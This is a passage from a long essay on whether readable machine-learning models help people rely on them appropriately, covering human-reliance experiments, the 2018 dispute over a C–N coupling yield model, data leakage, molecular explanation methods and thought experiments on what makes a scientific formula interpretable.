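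Trusting a model more can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 compounds will dissolve and gets 80 right. A chemist who accepts every answer is also right 80 times. A chemist who overrules the model on 15 of its wrong answers and five of its right ones is right 90 times. The second chemist is closer to appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. An explanation that persuaded this chemist to accept every answer would raise trust but reduce the number of correct answers from 90 to 80. Too little trust also does harm, because people then leave useful systems unused, as *Describe or Direct?*, a study of AI in medical imaging, points out.

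### Pricing apartments with a visible equation

The best-known test of whether readable models lead people to rely on them correctly is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft Research. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear equation.

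Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in nearly every case, the same prediction. Only the display of the model varied. Some participants saw an equation with two terms, which added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. Others saw an equation with eight terms. Two more groups saw a black box with two or eight inputs and no visible coefficients. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model at all.

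After practising on ten apartments, each participant guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between the guess and the prediction measured how well people could simulate the model, and the gap between the prediction and their final estimate measured how closely they followed it.

People who saw the two-term equation were clearly the best at guessing its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. In the first experiment, people with the two-term equation said they were more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment found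 no reliable difference in confidence.

The team also included apartments that the model priced badly. One, which they invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The equation adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they are worth in a one-bedroom apartment. All the groups with a model gave higher prices than the group without one, so the prediction had pulled their estimates up. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who saw only a black box. The table shows how this result changed across the experiments.

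| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people correct the mistake less when they saw the equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, like typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People gave their own estimates before they saw any model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd number of bathrooms | No clear difference |

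Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in mind. People who could simulate the equation had just written down a price that was too high, while people with a black box often assumed that it would allow for the odd layout and guessed lower. But the harm remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. The second is information overload, since people busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. This explanation fits the finding that the warning removed the harm. It also fits the results for the eight-term equation, which in the first two experiments did worst on simulation, on following the model and on the accuracy of the final estimates. Delaney's solubility equation has four terms, which falls between the two lengths tested.

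The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's answer divided by the distance between their first answer and the model's. If a chemist expects a log solubility of −2, a model predicts −3, and the chemist settles on −2.75, the weight is 0.75. People gave about the same weight to the two-term equation, the eight-input black box, and the black box when the screen attributed its predictions to a human expert.

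These experiments tested whether people correct a model case by case. People can also use a readable model to look for its flaws, as the researchers did. They saw from the coefficients that the model must overvalue bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment to expose the error. They remark that a black box would have made this much harder. Participants saw the same coefficients, but their task was to price apartments, not to look for cases where the model would fail.

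### Data scientists and planted errors

Participants did have to judge the model in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The team gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company US census records from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a readable additive model, of the same family as the one that sorted the images of cold atoms, and saw its curves. The other five saw Shapley values (post-hoc scores for each input) for a less readable model of about the same accuracy.

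The team had first interviewed six other data scientists about the problems they meet in their work, and built six such problems into the task. For example, they replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as might happen when someone handles missing values carelessly. This made the predicted chance of a high income jump at age 38. They also gave federal workers three different job labels.

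The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. Four of the eleven questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed the duplicate labels. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The readable model's curve displayed the error, as advocates of such models say it should, but one participant who saw the jump accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

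A larger comparison surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately than those who saw Shapley values, and found the task less tiring. About half of each group saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This lowered people's confidence in the model, especially among those who saw the additive model. These results support the readable model, but the false labels made no significant difference to how ready people thought the model was for use, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards using it. Fewer than 6 percent could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant.

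Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. This suggests that a scientist without such experience is more likely to accept a bad model. However, participants did not need to be experts on incomes, and a labour economist might have spotted the jump at 38 immediately.

### What people add to an explanation

People can also read a model's display correctly and still draw conclusions it does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 online participants with two readable models, a decision tree and a logistic regression. The study explained the models by writing out their structure, drawing a map of their decisions, ranking their inputs, or giving the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. For each explanation, participants judged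 one statement that it supported and one that it left open.

The map and the ranking were the easiest to understand, but also the most likely to mislead people into treating the open statement as settled by the explanation. People who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. The written-out structure was harder to understand but misled fewer people. This is a reason for scientists to read the formula itself rather than a chart of which inputs matter most, even if the chart seems clearer.

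Xuan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in public policy, in which people found black-box models just as explainable as a linear equation and a decision tree, possibly because the readable models gave them too much information. In another experiment, on university admissions, seeing how an algorithm worked improved people's understanding but did not make them feel that they understood it better. Users' sense of how well they understand a readable model is therefore a poor guide to whether it is helping them.

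Most later experiments have tested post-hoc explanations of black boxes, and their results conflict. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), showing people scores for the inputs, similar past examples, or both did not improve reliance compared with showing the AI's advice alone. Examples led people to follow wrong advice more often, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an older study by Chen and colleagues in which examples were the only kind of explanation that improved non-experts' accuracy.

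*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports clearer gains on a task close to laboratory work. Participants worked with Bayesian optimisation, which chemists use to tune reactions. The method uses the results so far to suggest which settings to try next. Explanations improved participants' performance, understanding and trust without adding mental effort, and their format made no difference. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports a gain. One possible reason for the conflict is that some tasks let people check an explanation against something they know or can see, while in others the explanation only gives them another reason to agree.

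### Clinicians, laboratory staff and weather forecasters

Clinicians are a closer match than online volunteers for physicists and chemists who don't specialise in machine learning, because they know their field well but often have no machine learning training. Despite their expertise, they have relied on AI too much. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large simulation of clinical decisions with medical experts, explanations in words led to severe over-reliance, though they could help when combined with images that highlighted the relevant areas. Explanations were most useful when they were correct for correct advice and incorrect for incorrect advice, so a convincing explanation of a wrong answer did harm. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2022) found through interviews and tests that clinicians generally liked explanations, but that a considerable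 number showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations made them more confident but had no significant effect on their trust or reliance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without.

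*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, which is close to a readable model. Doctors have long used the score to judge whether a sore throat is a strep infection, adding points for signs such as fever and the absence of a cough. Clinicians rated their trust at 4.95 on average with the Centor score and 4.62 with an AI that displayed the contribution of each input. According to the title, the AI improved accuracy, so the clinicians did better with the tool they trusted less. They may have trusted the Centor score as much because it was familiar as because they could read it.

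The closest evidence on chemists is *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), a study of laboratory staff whose title states its result. Among physical scientists, the most relevant work is on weather. A Korean team that included the national meteorological institute built an interface to explain a rainfall model, and *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reports that the explanations increased users' trust and made the forecasts more useful for decisions. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a similar tool, but only three experts in meteorology or explainable AI assessed it, and there was no comparison group. Both tools explain complicated models instead of using readable ones, and greater trust in a forecast is an improvement only if the forecast is reliable.

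### One expert and the COVID-19 formulas

In the COVID-19 part of the 2022 competition, eight programs looked for formulas that forecast cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. They used figures from the previous two weeks and data on vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. Maimuna Majumder, an infectious-disease specialist and a co-author of the paper by de Franca and colleagues, gave each formula a trust rating from 1 to 5.

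The winner was uDSR, a program that combines neural networks with genetic programming and other methods. Its formula for deaths was nearly linear, a weighted sum with one term that combined two variables. De Franca and colleagues considered it plausible, fairly simple and good at prediction. In at least this case, the formula a field expert trusted was also a simple one.

It is hard to tell how much the expert's opinion contributed to the ranking. SRBench, the project that ran the competition, lists uDSR first with a score of 5.75 and PySR sixth with 4.17. These scores combine accuracy, simplicity and trust, so a simple, accurate formula would have had an advantage even if the expert had rated all the formulas the same.

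We cannot tell from the ratings whether readability improves judgement. Only one expert gave ratings, so her responses may not be typical. None of the models was a black box, so we don't know whether she would have trusted an unreadable forecast less or judged it less well. Nobody checked whether the formulas she trusted predicted the following months better than the ones she distrusted.

How the formulas were selected, tested and shown adds to the difficulty. The organisers ran each program ten times and kept the formula that scored best on the test data. The test weeks came in three-week blocks between the five-week blocks used for the search, and predicting those is easier than forecasting beyond the end of the data. The screen also showed the scores, the graphs and the program's name beside each formula, so the expert could have formed an opinion without reading the formula.

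De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that rating the formulas was hard even for an expert, who first had to decide what makes a model interpretable. Comparing formulas in pairs would have given more consistent judgements, but with eight programs and three quantities, the expert would have had to compare 84 pairs instead of rating 24 formulas.

### From lay participants to scientists

Much of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from studies of people with no special knowledge of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such reliance, found that the studies average about 309 participants and draw heavily on lay people and crowd workers. Many also simulate the AI instead of using a real one. According to the review, results from crowd workers on complex tasks may not represent real users.

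Few studies include both experts and lay people. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested dermatology specialists and 104 lay participants, but the specialists diagnosed skin diseases while the lay participants played blackjack, so any difference between the groups could come from the task. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers would need to show both groups the same model making the same mistakes.

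Some of the findings probably do carry over to experts. Information overload can affect people who know the subject well, and a chemist who looks up four coefficients for the fiftieth compound of the day may well miss that the compound carries a charge. The studies of clinicians suggest that confirmation bias could even be stronger in experts, who have more beliefs to confirm and more ways to explain an odd result.

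Other findings may not apply to scientists. The apartment participants were paid $1.00 to $2.50 and had no reason to test the equation, whereas a physicist who plans to publish a formula can spend days trying extreme values, checking units and plotting the errors. Physicists are also used to asking where an equation breaks down, which is how the researchers found the bathroom problem. The lay results are therefore a better guide to scientists who routinely apply a finished equation than to those deciding whether to believe a new one.

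Even scientists who choose readable models may check them less than they could. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only readable models. When asked how they tested whether their explanations were correct, some of the nine said the model was interpretable by design, and the others mentioned comparisons with expert knowledge or user studies. None used a numerical measure. That is reasonable for the explanation itself, because a formula shows exactly how the model makes its predictions. But the formula can still be wrong about what it describes, as the apartment equation was.

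The apartment experiments suggest two simple habits for routine use. Chemists can write down the value they expect before calculating a prediction, as participants did in the third experiment. They can also have the software flag any compound whose properties are unusual compared with the data used to fit the equation, which would serve the same purpose as the warning in the fourth experiment.

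## Finding errors and shortcuts in chemical machine learning

In 2018, two research groups argued in the journal *Science* over whether a model that predicted the results of chemical reactions had learned any chemistry. One group had looked inside the model and found chemistry that made sense, but the other ran a control experiment and found that the model could do almost as well without that chemistry. The dispute is directly relevant to the idea that looking inside a model exposes its errors.

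### A model of reaction yields

The reaction was the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, in which a palladium catalyst joins a nitrogen atom to a carbon atom in a ring. Drug companies value this C–N coupling, but it often works badly on molecules that contain isoxazoles, small rings with a nitrogen atom next to an oxygen atom. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. A robot at the drug company Merck ran 4,608 tiny reactions, including controls. These combined 15 starting materials, four ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and adjust its behaviour), three bases and 23 isoxazoles, which the team added separately to measure how much each one interfered.

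Software calculated 120 descriptors for each reaction, such as the charges on particular atoms, so the team didn't have to choose them from a theory of how the reaction works. The team trained several kinds of model on a random 70 percent of the reactions and tested them on the rest. Linear equations, which people can read, predicted poorly. The best model was a random forest, a set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Its typical error was 7.8 percentage points and its R² was 0.92. When the team trained it on 15 isoxazoles and tested it on eight others, the error rose to 11.3 points and the R² fell to 0.83.

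A random forest is too complex to follow as a whole, so Ahneman and colleagues measured each descriptor's importance by shuffling its values among the reactions, retraining the forest and recording how much the error rose. Four of the five most important descriptors belonged to the isoxazole, and together they suggested that isoxazoles that readily accept electrons harm the reaction most. The team guessed that palladium was breaking the nitrogen-oxygen bond in these molecules instead of reacting with the starting material. To test this, they mixed two isoxazoles with a palladium compound. One did not react, while the other reacted at that bond within an hour. When the reactive isoxazole competed with a starting material, the palladium reacted with roughly equal amounts of each.

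### Random numbers in place of chemistry

Kangway Chuang, a chemist who had recently joined Michael Keiser's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, read an early online version of the paper. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), he found flaws in key graphs and tables within days, and he and Keiser helped the researchers fix minor bugs in their code. Chuang then replaced the chemical descriptors with random numbers and trained the same kind of model again.

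The predictions hardly changed with random numbers. A later review, *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*, gives the error in that case as 7.9 points and the R² as 0.91. Chuang and Keiser (2018) concluded in *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* that the original experiments could not distinguish a model that used chemistry from one that did not.

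The random numbers worked because each molecule kept the same ones throughout, so they identified it. Each isoxazole took part in up to 180 reactions (15 × 4 × 3), and a random 70 percent of the data contains about 126 of them. From those, the random forest could learn that a particular isoxazole sharply lowers yields, without any information about its structure, and use this to predict the other 54 or so.

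The original team replied that a label identifying a molecule doesn't help a model make predictions about molecules absent from its training data. *Response to Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine ..."* (2018) reported that the chemical descriptors did significantly better on such molecules. Jesús Estrada, one of the team, told Chemistry World that a fair test should include molecules with extreme effects. A model with no information about a new molecule can only predict something close to the average, so its errors are largest for molecules with extreme effects, such as severe poisons. Olexandr Isayev, a chemist outside both groups, thought that "the truth is probably somewhere in between".

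Three years later, the laboratory that built the model tested it more strictly. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) left out all the reactions of one isoxazole at a time. They compared each model with a random forest trained on random numbers and with a plain average of the yields that the other isoxazoles gave under the same conditions. Only the random forest with chemical descriptors beat both. The team wrote that its advantage over random numbers, 2 to 6 percent, "will not make the model more useful for prediction". On a second set of 740 reactions, which turn alcohols into fluorine compounds, none of the models was reliably better than the plain average, which a chemist can calculate by hand and which is easier to understand than any of them.

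Other groups have since used the C–N data as a standard benchmark. The benchmark includes four tests on isoxazoles that the models did not see in training, according to *Reaction classification and yield prediction using the differential reaction fingerprint DRFP*. The table gives R² scores from *ReactionT5*.

| Model | Random split | Unseen isoxazoles, average of four tests | Unseen isoxazoles, worst test |
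|---|---|---|---|
| Ahneman and colleagues' descriptors | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| MFF, which uses structural fragments | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Yield-BERT, a language-type network | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| CompoundT5, a language-type network | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| ReactionT5, which first trained on other reactions | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

A chemist who chose a model by its score on the random split would pick CompoundT5, although ReactionT5 is clearly better on new isoxazoles. Yields from ordinary laboratory work are even harder to predict. The yield review describes a network, YieldGNN, that reached an R² of 0.957 on the robot's reactions but only 0.049 on reactions from AstraZeneca's electronic laboratory notebooks.

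### The control and the interpretation

The interpretation had seemed sound, and follow-up laboratory work had supported it, but a control experiment exposed the problem. The importance scores could not have revealed the shortcut, because any descriptor that helps the forest tell the isoxazoles apart becomes important, and with about two dozen isoxazoles, many descriptors can do that.

A readable model might have misled chemists in the same way. For example, a small decision tree might have split the molecules by whether a certain carbon atom's NMR shift (a measure of its electronic surroundings) was above 150. That rule would look like chemistry, but it might only identify molecules the tree had been trained on. To find out, a chemist would have to try the tree on new isoxazoles or replace the shifts with random numbers.

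Keiser (2019) listed three kinds of control for scientific machine learning in his workshop slides, *the logic of exclusions*. Researchers can look inside the model and ask whether it makes scientific sense, fit several models to look for a hidden variable, or remove the information that ought to matter and see whether the model fails. He put the C–N case in the third group. This kind of control requires little knowledge of algorithms, since a chemist only has to replace some columns of numbers and rerun the program. Laboratory scientists already do the same when they repeat an experiment without the key ingredient. Chuang did need the original data, though, and he knew both chemistry and machine learning. He and Keiser warn in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* that free toolkits now give researchers in many fields powerful models that readily exploit experimental artefacts.

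Keiser told UCSF that the chemical features may well affect the yields, and that the study had only failed to show it. Żurański and colleagues later used the same method to interpret their model. They replaced the descriptors of one ingredient at a time with random numbers and found that only the isoxazoles' descriptors mattered. The most important of these was the NMR shift of the carbon next to the nitrogen. Yields jumped once it passed about 150 parts per million, and the isoxazoles below that value mostly had a hydrogen atom on that carbon. The team proposed that palladium helps such molecules rearrange into something that harms the reaction. When they added the compound that one isoxazole would turn into, it severely inhibited the reaction.

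The 2018 paper had also ranked this shift among the most important descriptors, but the isoxazole that reacted with palladium in that study had the largest predicted shift in the test set. Unless the two papers number the atoms differently, their trends are opposite. An importance score doesn't show the direction of a descriptor's effect, so chemists can fit either explanation to it. Both teams acknowledged that chemists could have reached their hypotheses without a model.

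### Data leakage

The C–N case is an example of data leakage. The test examples share information with the training data that the model will not have in actual use, so the score overstates how well the model works. In the invented example below, a model predicts a reaction's yield by averaging the yields it has seen with the same additive.

| Additive | Yields in training (%) | Prediction (%) | Yield in the test (%) |
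|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78, 80, 82 | 80 | 84 |
| B | 39, 41, 43 | 41 | 37 |
| C | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 11 |
| D, not in training | none | 44 (average of all) | 70 |

The model is never wrong by more than four points on the first three additives, but it misses by 26 points on additive D. Testing on only the first three is still fair if a chemist just wants to fill gaps in a table of known additives, so whether the test has data leakage depends on the intended use.

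Leakage can also occur before training. Żurański and colleagues warn against choosing descriptors with the entire dataset before setting some molecules aside for testing. With 20 compounds and 1,000 columns of random numbers, the best column will typically have a correlation of about 0.7 with the measured property by chance. If the selection included the test compounds, that column will appear to predict them too. Searches like SISSO are especially at risk because they choose from huge pools of candidate descriptors.

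Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have collected reviews that found leakage in published research. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By 2024, the list on their website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The counts include only cases that somebody looked for and found, so they don't measure what share of papers have the problem.

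Reading a model can reveal some kinds of leakage. If a formula for yield contains the weight of the purified product, any chemist will see that this weight isn't known before the reaction. But reading doesn't help when near-copies of the test molecules are in the training data, because the formula looks the same with or without them. Comparing the model's error with experimental noise is a better check. In the yield review, repeated records of the same reactions in large databases typically differed by about 16 percentage points in yield. A model that claims a much smaller error on such data is probably relying on something other than chemistry.

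### Feature scores and altered molecules

Chemists who use a black box often add a post-hoc explanation, and the most popular kind in molecular design is based on Shapley values. Suppose a model gives an average compound a 0.3 probability of causing mutations and gives a compound with a nitro group and an aromatic ring 0.9. With only the nitro group the model would give 0.7, and with only the ring 0.4. If the nitro group is added first, it contributes 0.4 and the ring then contributes 0.2. If the ring is added first, it contributes 0.1 and the nitro group 0.5. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.45 for the nitro group and 0.15 for the ring, and they add up to the difference between 0.3 and 0.9.

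The number of combinations doubles with every extra feature, so 20 features require about a million. Programs therefore estimate the scores from a sample, usually with a method called SHAP. Lamens and Bajorath (2026) explain in *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research* that a model needs a value for every input, so the program has to fill in the missing ones, usually with values from other molecules. When properties go together, as weight and size do, this can produce combinations of values that no real molecule has. Different versions of SHAP also disagree. For one compound that a network had classified correctly, DeepSHAP gave an aminoisoxazole ring a positive score, while KernelSHAP gave it a negative one.

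Chemists usually see the scores as colours on a drawing of the molecule. The drawing does not show fragments that the molecule lacks, although their absence can also raise or lower the prediction.

A counterfactual molecule closely resembles the original but gets a different prediction from the model. One method cuts the molecules in a dataset into cores and side groups, attaches other side groups to each core, runs the model on every new combination and keeps those that change the prediction. Lamens and Bajorath cite a study in which adding just a methyl group reversed a toxicity prediction. Counterfactuals suit chemists well because they can often make both molecules and measure the difference. However, a counterfactual only describes the model, so if the model relies on a shortcut, the predicted difference may not appear in the laboratory.

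Another method, MolAnchor, produces rules such as "if this fragment is present, the model predicts an active compound". These rules are about as readable as a decision tree, but each one explains the model's prediction for a particular molecule and is not the model itself.

### Do the explanations match chemistry, or each other?

Researchers can check an explanation when they already know the right answer. Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, trained a network to detect common groups of atoms, such as the hydroxyl group, so the explanation should highlight the atoms in those groups. The network detected the groups perfectly. Four of the five explanation methods picked out the right atoms, while the fifth, Grad-CAM, also assigned importance to neighbouring atoms.

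They then trained the network on about 7,000 compounds from the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a substance causes mutations. It reached an ROC–AUC of 0.85, meaning it has an 85% chance of ranking a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one (guessing would give 50%). In Khasanova and Tetko's three example molecules, the methods highlighted fragments that toxicologists already regard as warning signs, including an epoxide, a strained three-membered ring.

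Next, they deliberately mislabeled up to half of the training compounds. As the model got worse, the methods agreed less, and agreement dropped sharply once the ROC–AUC fell to about 0.65. They advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its explanations, but a model that succeeds through leakage would pass this check because it scores well. Explanations are a poor way for non-specialists to detect a bad model, since they are least dependable when the model is bad. Disagreement between methods could itself serve as a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five methods work in closely related ways and gave nearly identical results at every level of noise.

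Chemists can write the same molecule in several ways. In the text notation SMILES, for example, ethanol can be CCO or OCC. Hartog (2025) tested the effect of this earlier, in *Current Limitations of Text-based Molecular Representations for Machine Learning*, and found that explanations of toxicity predictions varied considerably between notations of one molecule. The explanations also varied between methods and in how well they matched experts' lists of toxic fragments. Often they reflected how the program split the text into symbols instead of anything the model had learned. Khasanova and Tetko attribute such inconsistencies mainly to weak models, since those in the earlier work had scores of only 0.64 to 0.72. But they used one standard notation per molecule, so they did not show that a good model would give the same explanation for CCO and OCC.

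The clearest case of explanations exposing a fault in a model comes from a program called WISP. It scores explanations using matched molecular pairs, which are pairs of molecules that differ in only one place. A good explanation should attribute any difference in a property to the place where the molecules differ. *When Machine Learning Models Learn Chemistry II* (2025) reports that, on Ames data, WISP showed that a model had failed to learn the underlying chemistry and relied mainly on numerical correlations. Khasanova and Tetko judged their own network much more favourably on the same kind of data. The models differed, so both conclusions may be right, but Khasanova and Tetko's three well-chosen molecules are weaker evidence than a score over many pairs. WISP also revealed cases in yield prediction where normally reliable explanation methods gave no useful insight.

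Control experiments have also caught shortcuts in newer models. Lamens and Bajorath describe a language model that designed compounds to bind to a given protein, which it received as a sequence of letters. The model reproduced known active compounds for proteins held back from its final training. It still did so when researchers scrambled the sequences, as long as about 50 to 60 percent of the original remained, no matter which parts. This test showed, without any explanation method, that the model was relying on similarity to the training data and on memorised compounds, and had not learned which parts of a protein matter for binding.

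### What chemists do with the predictions

Lamens and Bajorath write that chemists rarely use black-box predictions to guide experiments, and are unlikely to make a compound if they can't understand why the model recommends it. Making a new compound can take weeks, so it is reasonable for chemists to want an explanation as well as a prediction. An explanation in terms of fragments of the molecule also gives them something to test. But Lamens and Bajorath did not measure how often chemists reject such predictions. They support the claim by citing a *Nature* article about black boxes and a short piece by Rudin, neither of which studied chemists. *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* (2022) likewise reports that chemists can be sceptical of deep learning, and recommends building an accurate black-box model and explaining it afterwards.

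Good tests may persuade chemists as well. *Advancing Drug Discovery through Academia–Industry Collaborations* describes how Merck and two groups at MIT returned to C–N coupling with about 4,000 different products. They split the data in five ways to test the models on both familiar and unfamiliar molecules. They used the predictions to decide which difficult reactions to try in the laboratory, and a larger share of the couplings succeeded.

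None of this work compared chemists' decisions with and without explanations. The tests of molecular explanations compared them with known fragments, with measured differences or with one another. In the previous section, the study of biochemistry laboratory staff was about trust, and the experiments on correcting a model's mistakes used online volunteers and data scientists. Ahneman and colleagues did choose an experiment because of an explanation, but nobody knows what they would have tried without it.

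A drug company could run the missing experiment on whether explanations help chemists catch errors, using compounds it has already made and measured. One group of its chemists would choose ten of fifty compounds using only a model's predictions, and another would also see the explanations. Half of each group would unknowingly use a model trained on random numbers. Chemists who see explanations should reject that model sooner if explanations help them catch errors, but choose its compounds with more confidence if explanations mainly reassure them.

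## When a formula has a physical meaning

The chemists who studied the palladium reaction wanted to know why some isoxazoles spoiled it, so they proposed a process, such as a bond breaking, and tested it in the laboratory. Scientists try to do the same with a formula by looking for a mechanism, the physical process or principle that a term stands for. Finding a mechanism is the fourth step from a search to a discovery, but many papers treat it as an automatic result of finding a short formula.

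Rowan and Doostan (2025) dispute this in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*. The two aerospace engineers base their conceptual argument on thought experiments and history, and did not study how scientists read formulas.

### Sparsity, transparency and mechanism

The engineers Rowan and Doostan found three meanings of "interpretable" in 16 papers on symbolic regression and related methods. Sparsity means that a formula is compact and uses familiar functions. Transparency means that a reader can easily infer the formula's behaviour over a wide range of inputs by looking at it. Mechanism means that the reader knows what the formula physically represents. All 16 papers relied on sparsity, eight of them also on transparency, and only two on mechanism. Few of the papers define "interpretable", so Rowan and Doostan often had to infer its meaning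 from context. They also chose the papers themselves, so the counts don't measure how common each meaning is in the field.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) also rejects sparsity as a general requirement, repeating Rudin's remark that it is useful in some domains and not in others. Rowan and Doostan go further and leave sparsity out of their definition. They consider a model interpretable if scientists trained in the relevant field can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model derived that way. An empirical part is something scientists have to measure but whose role they know, such as the constant G in Newton's law of gravity.

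This is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, which also depends on knowledge of the field. The two papers therefore disagree less than their different terms suggest.

### A beam and a test score

Rowan and Doostan imagine a beam fixed at one end, with a force F pushing on the other. A search finds that the end moves by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. Suppose λ₁ is 2 millimetres per newton and λ₂ is 0.05 millimetres per newton squared. A force of 10 newtons moves the end by 15 millimetres and 20 newtons moves it by 20, but 30 newtons moves it by only 15 again. An engineer knows that pushing harder doesn't straighten a beam, so they would not use the formula beyond 20 newtons. This is the benefit of transparency.

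The engineer can also interpret the first term as the ordinary springiness of the beam and the second as its stiffening under large bends. But anyone who can read the formula this way already knew about both effects. The search has produced useful estimates of two constants, but it hasn't revealed a new law.

Readers can also give a term the wrong physical meaning. A straight beam bends equally far up and down, so reversing the force should reverse the movement without changing its size. The formula gives 15 millimetres for a force of 10 newtons in one direction and 25 millimetres in the other, because its squared term does not change sign with the force. The squared term may fit measurements made in one direction, but the theory of stiffening produces a term in F³, which does change sign.

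Now let F be the hours a student spends studying and u the student's test score relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but its terms no longer correspond to anything known. It predicts that scores fall after 20 hours. Perhaps long study exhausts students, perhaps weaker students study longer, or perhaps the search had too little data on long hours. The only explanation available from the formula is that F has passed λ₁/2λ₂. Rowan and Doostan think this explanation may satisfy a machine learning researcher, but not a scientist who wants to know the cause.

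A user can guarantee that every term has a meaning by giving the search a library of only known mechanisms, as one of the 16 papers did. The search can then identify which mechanisms are at work, but it can't find a new one.

### A short equation with an unfamiliar term

The next thought experiment concerns a substance carried along a channel. Its concentration c depends on the position x and the time t, and a search returns

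∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

Here ∂c/∂t is how fast the concentration changes at a fixed place, and ∂c/∂x is how steeply it changes along the channel.

A physicist can derive the λ₁ and λ₂ terms from the conservation of mass. The amount of substance in a short stretch of the channel changes by what flows in at one end minus what flows out at the other. The current carries the substance past any point at a rate λ₁c, where λ₁ is the current's speed and c is the concentration. Diffusion moves the substance toward lower concentration at a rate of λ₂ times the gradient of c. Putting both flows into the balance gives the two terms. The λ₃ term describes a reaction that makes more of the substance in proportion to how much is already there.

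The λ₄ term is just as short, but Rowan and Doostan chose it because it matches no familiar mechanism. If λ₄ is positive, the term removes the substance fastest where the concentration is both high and changing steeply. A physicist can derive that, in a cloud with a single peak, the term removes a total of λ₄ times the square of the peak concentration per second, so a narrow cloud and a broad one with equal peaks lose equal amounts. This strange prediction could be tested without any idea of the cause. But a physicist can't tell from the term whether steep gradients destroy the substance or the cloud's edges creep inwards, like the front of a flame, because both processes can give the same mathematics.

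The term may look unfamiliar because it is an error. But Rowan and Doostan point out that if scientists accept only terms they already recognise, a search can never lead to a discovery. That is a good reason not to reject the term on sight, but not a reason to believe it. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), a review, argues that a new concept won't come from a single fit, and usually emerges when the same mathematical structure appears in several situations. Researchers should therefore collect data where the candidate equations disagree and then revise them. If the λ₄ term describes a real process, it should reappear in other channels and with other starting clouds.

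### A long formula with a clear meaning

The engineers' opposite example is a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched material, such as rubber:

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 ln[(1 + e^(−1.356 I₂))^1.314 × (1 + e^(0.755 I₁))^0.515 × (1 + e^(0.135 I₁ − 0.319 I₂ − 0.329J))^1.874 + 1] − 6.686

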